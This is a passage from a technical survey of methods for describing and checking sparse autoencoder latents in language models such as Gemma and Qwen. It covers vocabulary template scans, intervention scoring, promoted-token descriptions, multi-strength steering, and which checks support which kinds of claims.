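This is good evidence against calling any of these latents a detector of reasoning. It doesn't show how often that description would fail on ordinary text, because Gemini was searching for failures. Running the same search on a latent with a well-supported description, such as the Arabic script latent, would be a helpful control. If Gemini also found three counterexamples of each kind for that latent, its counterexamples for the reasoning latents would be weaker evidence. The researchers also point out that reasoning could be spread over many latents, none of which tracks it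 alone.

The researchers give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose each piece of reasoning adds 1 to an activation vector in the direction for "wait". It also adds a component of length 1 that varies with the wording and the steps and is spread over 100 other directions, about 0.1 in each. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of activation, activating a latent lowers the total loss only if the component in its direction is above 0.25, because below that the penalty grows faster than the squared error falls. The "wait" latent keeps an activation of 0.75. Only about one of the other 100 directions exceeds the threshold, and the researchers' theorem implies that the SAE keeps at most 1.4% of the varying component's squared length on average. The calculation assumes an SAE that already has a latent for every relevant direction, so it shows a bias in the penalty rather than what happens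 in training.

### Probing with short templates

To find tokens that nobody has linked to a latent, researchers can run each token in the model's vocabulary through a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which ones activate the latent. Inserting the latent's known tokens into new text can't reveal these.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this tool to an agent, a language model that chooses its own tests and revises its descriptions. One latent in layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B fired strongly on "endforeach", a keyword that closes a loop in the programming language PHP. Across six templates, the token ranked first among all tokens five times and second once, with activations between 23 and 33. It doesn't appear in any of the latent's saved examples on Neuronpedia. The researchers note that it may still occur in the corpus, but someone who reads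 only the saved examples would have no reason to think of it.

Saved examples can be misleading, as they were for one latent in layer 18. Neuronpedia had 45 examples for it, and in most of them the active token was the English word "the". The template scan, which put each token directly after the start-of-text token, found 22 active tokens, none of which appeared in those examples. The strongest was "InThe", with an activation of 40, and others included the Italian "nella" and "nei", which also mean "in the". Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew activated the latent too, so it apparently responds to "in the" in many languages.

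The agent's most specific description mentioned only the Italian words. It still got a perfect score, because every sentence written to fit it activated the latent and every sentence written to fall just outside it did not. "InThe" lies outside that description and activates the latent more than any Italian word, so the test sentences must not have included it. A better test would have used the other tokens from the scan.

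The results also depend on the template. Another latent in layer 18 did not activate on any of the 255,994 ordinary tokens when each was scanned with no words before it. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, the latent activated on 39 of them, including "flawless" and "reassurance". An empty scan therefore shows only that the latent needs more context. Short templates are unlikely to work for a latent that responds to a whole paragraph.

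Liu and colleagues compared template scans with Neuronpedia's saved examples as starting points for describing 100 latents. They scored each description by the harmonic mean of the share of matching sentences that activated the latent and the share of similar but non-matching sentences that didn't. After revision, descriptions that started from scans scored 88.5%, and those that started from saved examples scored 91.4%. Scans are therefore a reasonable substitute when no saved examples exist, but they work better as a supplement.

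These scans also need little text when only a few latents are being described. The first scan uses about 512,000 tokens and covers every latent in the SAE, compared with 4.7 million tokens for the text behind Neuronpedia's examples. But the agent ran further scans for five of the 100 latents, and these used 8.3 million tokens, so describing all 100 took more text than a full pass through the corpus.

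### Latents with a clearer effect on output

The second gap affects latents that don't follow a simple pattern in input text, whatever its source. Paulo and colleagues call a latent an output latent if its effect on the model's output is easy to explain in words. Their example is a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which can happen in text about companies, politicians or restaurants. To predict these places from the text, an explainer would have to work out much of what the model has computed up to that point. The latent's description from contexts scored only 0.6 in detection, even though one word is enough to describe its effect.

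To score descriptions of this kind, they introduced **intervention scoring**. The model continues a set of prompts normally, and then again while the researcher changes the latent's activation. A scorer reads each continuation and estimates the probability of the description z given that text. The score is the average gain:

S = average of log p(z | changed text) − average of log p(z | normal text)

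If the description "words about reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the changed text and 0.005 after the normal text, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. The gain is zero if a description is equally probable after both texts.

A very strong intervention can make any latent look easy to explain. If it forces the model to write "reputation" over and over, the description is obvious, but we learn little about the latent's ordinary role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token predictions (the KL divergence between the changed and normal predictions).

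In layer 32, latents of the trained SAE had higher intervention scores than those of a random SAE, and real descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other latents. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents that are hard to describe from contexts were, on average, a little easier to describe from their effects. This result comes from one late layer, where many latents are probably close to the output, but it shows that a low detection or fuzzing score isn't enough to call a latent meaningless.

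### Descriptions from promoted tokens

One can also write the description itself from a latent's effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to do this. The first multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a list of the tokens the latent promotes or suppresses most directly. The second raises the latent's activation while the model reads 32 random excerpts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turns either list into a description.

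The researchers compared these with descriptions from top contexts on two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five neutral ones, and a description passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the model being interpreted continued prompts such as "I think" with the latent amplified, and then with each of two other latents amplified. A judge picked the set of continuations that best matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

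Descriptions based on contexts generally did better on the input test, while those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but some were much smaller. Descriptions that combined all the evidence usually beat those from any single method on both tests. However, a description that is far too broad can pass the input test, so this result doesn't show that token lists make descriptions more exact.

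Two latents show why it helps to look at both the text a latent fires on and the words it promotes. One fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither the text nor the promoted words alone would suggest this connection. Liu and colleagues describe another that fires on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Puglia.

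Both groups also estimated how often the two sides differ. The first row covers 100 latents from Gemma 2, and the second covers 215. All of them have descriptions that passed the researchers' own tests for input and output.

| Study | Same concept on both sides | Different but related | No clear connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Liu and colleagues | 29% | 64% | 7% |

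In both studies, a description of the input alone would miss part of what most latents do. The shares depend on where one draws the line between "same" and "related". When two researchers classified 40 latents for Liu and colleagues, they agreed on only 70% of them. Some pairs may also look unconnected because their descriptions are poor. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' example, one description is "notable locations, organizations, or events" and the other is about self-reflection and purpose. Both are vague enough to fit many latents.

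Lists of promoted tokens can help with the first gap too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and built test prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the latents trained on the residual stream (the running total that passes from layer to layer) and for 9% of those trained on the output of a single component within each layer. Most of the successful prompts contained only the start-of-text token and one other token. These latents can therefore fire, but such short text is unusual, and they may never fire on anything a user would write.

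### Steering at several strengths

Researchers often check a latent's description by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation vectors while the model writes. If steering with a latent described as "cats" makes the model write about cats, the description appears to be right. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that testing one multiple is not enough, because a different multiple of the same direction can have a different effect.

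A latent in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top contexts contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the latent reduced this share to 34.4% at a strength of +500 and to zero at +1,000, although one would expect from the label that the share would stay the same or rise. At +500, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher about the nature of thought.

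But most of these answers weren't good text. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and repeated words or characters, flagged none of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore consider the change in voice only partly clean on Qwen.

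The effect was cleaner for a latent with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B. At −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The vocabulary was almost as varied as in normal text, and 89% of the answers passed the stricter check.

Every answer at −200 used "we", but 61% still contained a disclaimer, so these numbers don't show that one voice replaced the other. The fall in disclaimers is also roughly what we'd expect from the label, because a negative strength works against the latent. Only the model's use of "we" is new information, and it may not be part of the latent's normal role. An SAE latent never has a negative activation, so subtracting more than its current activation puts the model in a state that the latent can't produce.

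It is unknown how common such changes are. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no other coherent case, though Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to the model's text breaking down at the strengths that change its voice. They also took the top contexts from their own collection of model answers, and top contexts from a broad corpus might have shown the other voice.

A latent may also matter even if removing it alone has no visible effect, because other latents can compensate. The Qwen latent belongs to a group of three that respond to related subjects. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three sometimes left only the outline of a recipe, filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activation vectors about as much.

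A fall in performance is just as hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked candidate reasoning latents, each at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent and to 20.2% with another, although they summarise the changes as minimal. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The steering probably stopped the model from giving usable answers, in which case the drops are weak evidence about reasoning.

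### Describing latents without stored examples

Some methods describe a latent without using stored contexts. Liu and Deng use only the weights of the SAE and the model. They find the tokens that activate a latent by multiplying its encoder weights by each token's embedding. They find the tokens it promotes by using its decoder direction, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do. For example, one latent in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", which is enough to describe it without any contexts.

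Most latents don't produce such a clear list. Liu and Deng call a list coherent if its tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors and a few tokens dominate the scores. By this standard, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 have a coherent list of promoted tokens. They set the cutoffs by inspection, and other cutoffs would change this share. In Llama 3.1 8B, lists of activating tokens are often coherent in early layers but almost never after the first third of the model, while lists of promoted tokens become coherent only later. Neither list shows a condition such as "only after *don't*", because each covers one token at a time. A latent can also affect which earlier words the next layer attends to without promoting any particular token.

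The method still needs examples to check its predictions. Liu and Deng took each latent's strongest context, set the latent to zero there, and measured how much the score of the latent's top promoted token changed. In 88–100% of pairs, the change was larger than for another latent that fired at the same place and had no coherent list. This is good evidence that the lists reflect real effects, but only in the latents' strongest contexts. The effect could be much smaller in mid contexts.

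Once trained, SAEVerbalizer needs no contexts to describe a latent. But it still depends on stored examples, because Meng and colleagues trained it on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which come from top contexts. If those descriptions tend to be too narrow, SAEVerbalizer may learn to write narrow descriptions as well. Checking one of its descriptions still requires finding text that activates the latent and similar text that doesn't.

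### Which claims need which checks

The checks a description needs depend on whether it claims to say what triggers the latent, what the latent represents or what it causes.

Detection on held-out contexts supports claims about what triggers the latent in text like the corpus. To extend such a claim to other text, the researcher should scan the vocabulary with a few templates, including some built from the words that precede the peak in the stored contexts. For the invented latent that fires on new, later times, a good template would be "The concert has been postponed until" followed by each token. If the scan finds tokens that strongly activate the latent but that the description excludes, the description needs revising. The researcher should also measure activations on new sentences that fall just inside and just outside the description.

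**What the latent represents.** Testing this claim requires texts that contain the concept without its usual wording, and texts that contain the wording without the concept. The researcher writes a set of texts for each of the four combinations of concept and wording, present or absent, and counts how many texts in each set activate the latent. Fixing the texts in advance lets the researcher measure how often the claim fails, which a search for counterexamples can't do. The following results for a supposed reasoning latent are invented, with 50 texts in each cell.

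| | With phrases such as "let's break down" | Without such phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 88% activate it | 12% activate it |
| No reasoning | 74% activate it | 2% activate it |

The phrases raise the rate by more than 70 points whether or not the text contains reasoning, while reasoning adds only 10 to 14 points. The description should therefore name the phrases. Before ruling out the concept, the researcher should check whether another latent fires instead on reasoning that lacks the phrases, as happens in feature absorption.

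The list of tokens a latent promotes gives a quick first guess at what it causes, but testing that guess requires changing the latent's activation. Setting the latent to zero in top and mid contexts shows its effect at strengths that occur in practice. To support a claim that the latent can be used to control the model, the researcher also has to steer with it at several strengths, compare the results with steering along random directions of matched strength, and check the output for repeated words and phrases. If removing the latent changes nothing, the researcher should remove it together with the latents most similar to it before concluding that it has no effect.
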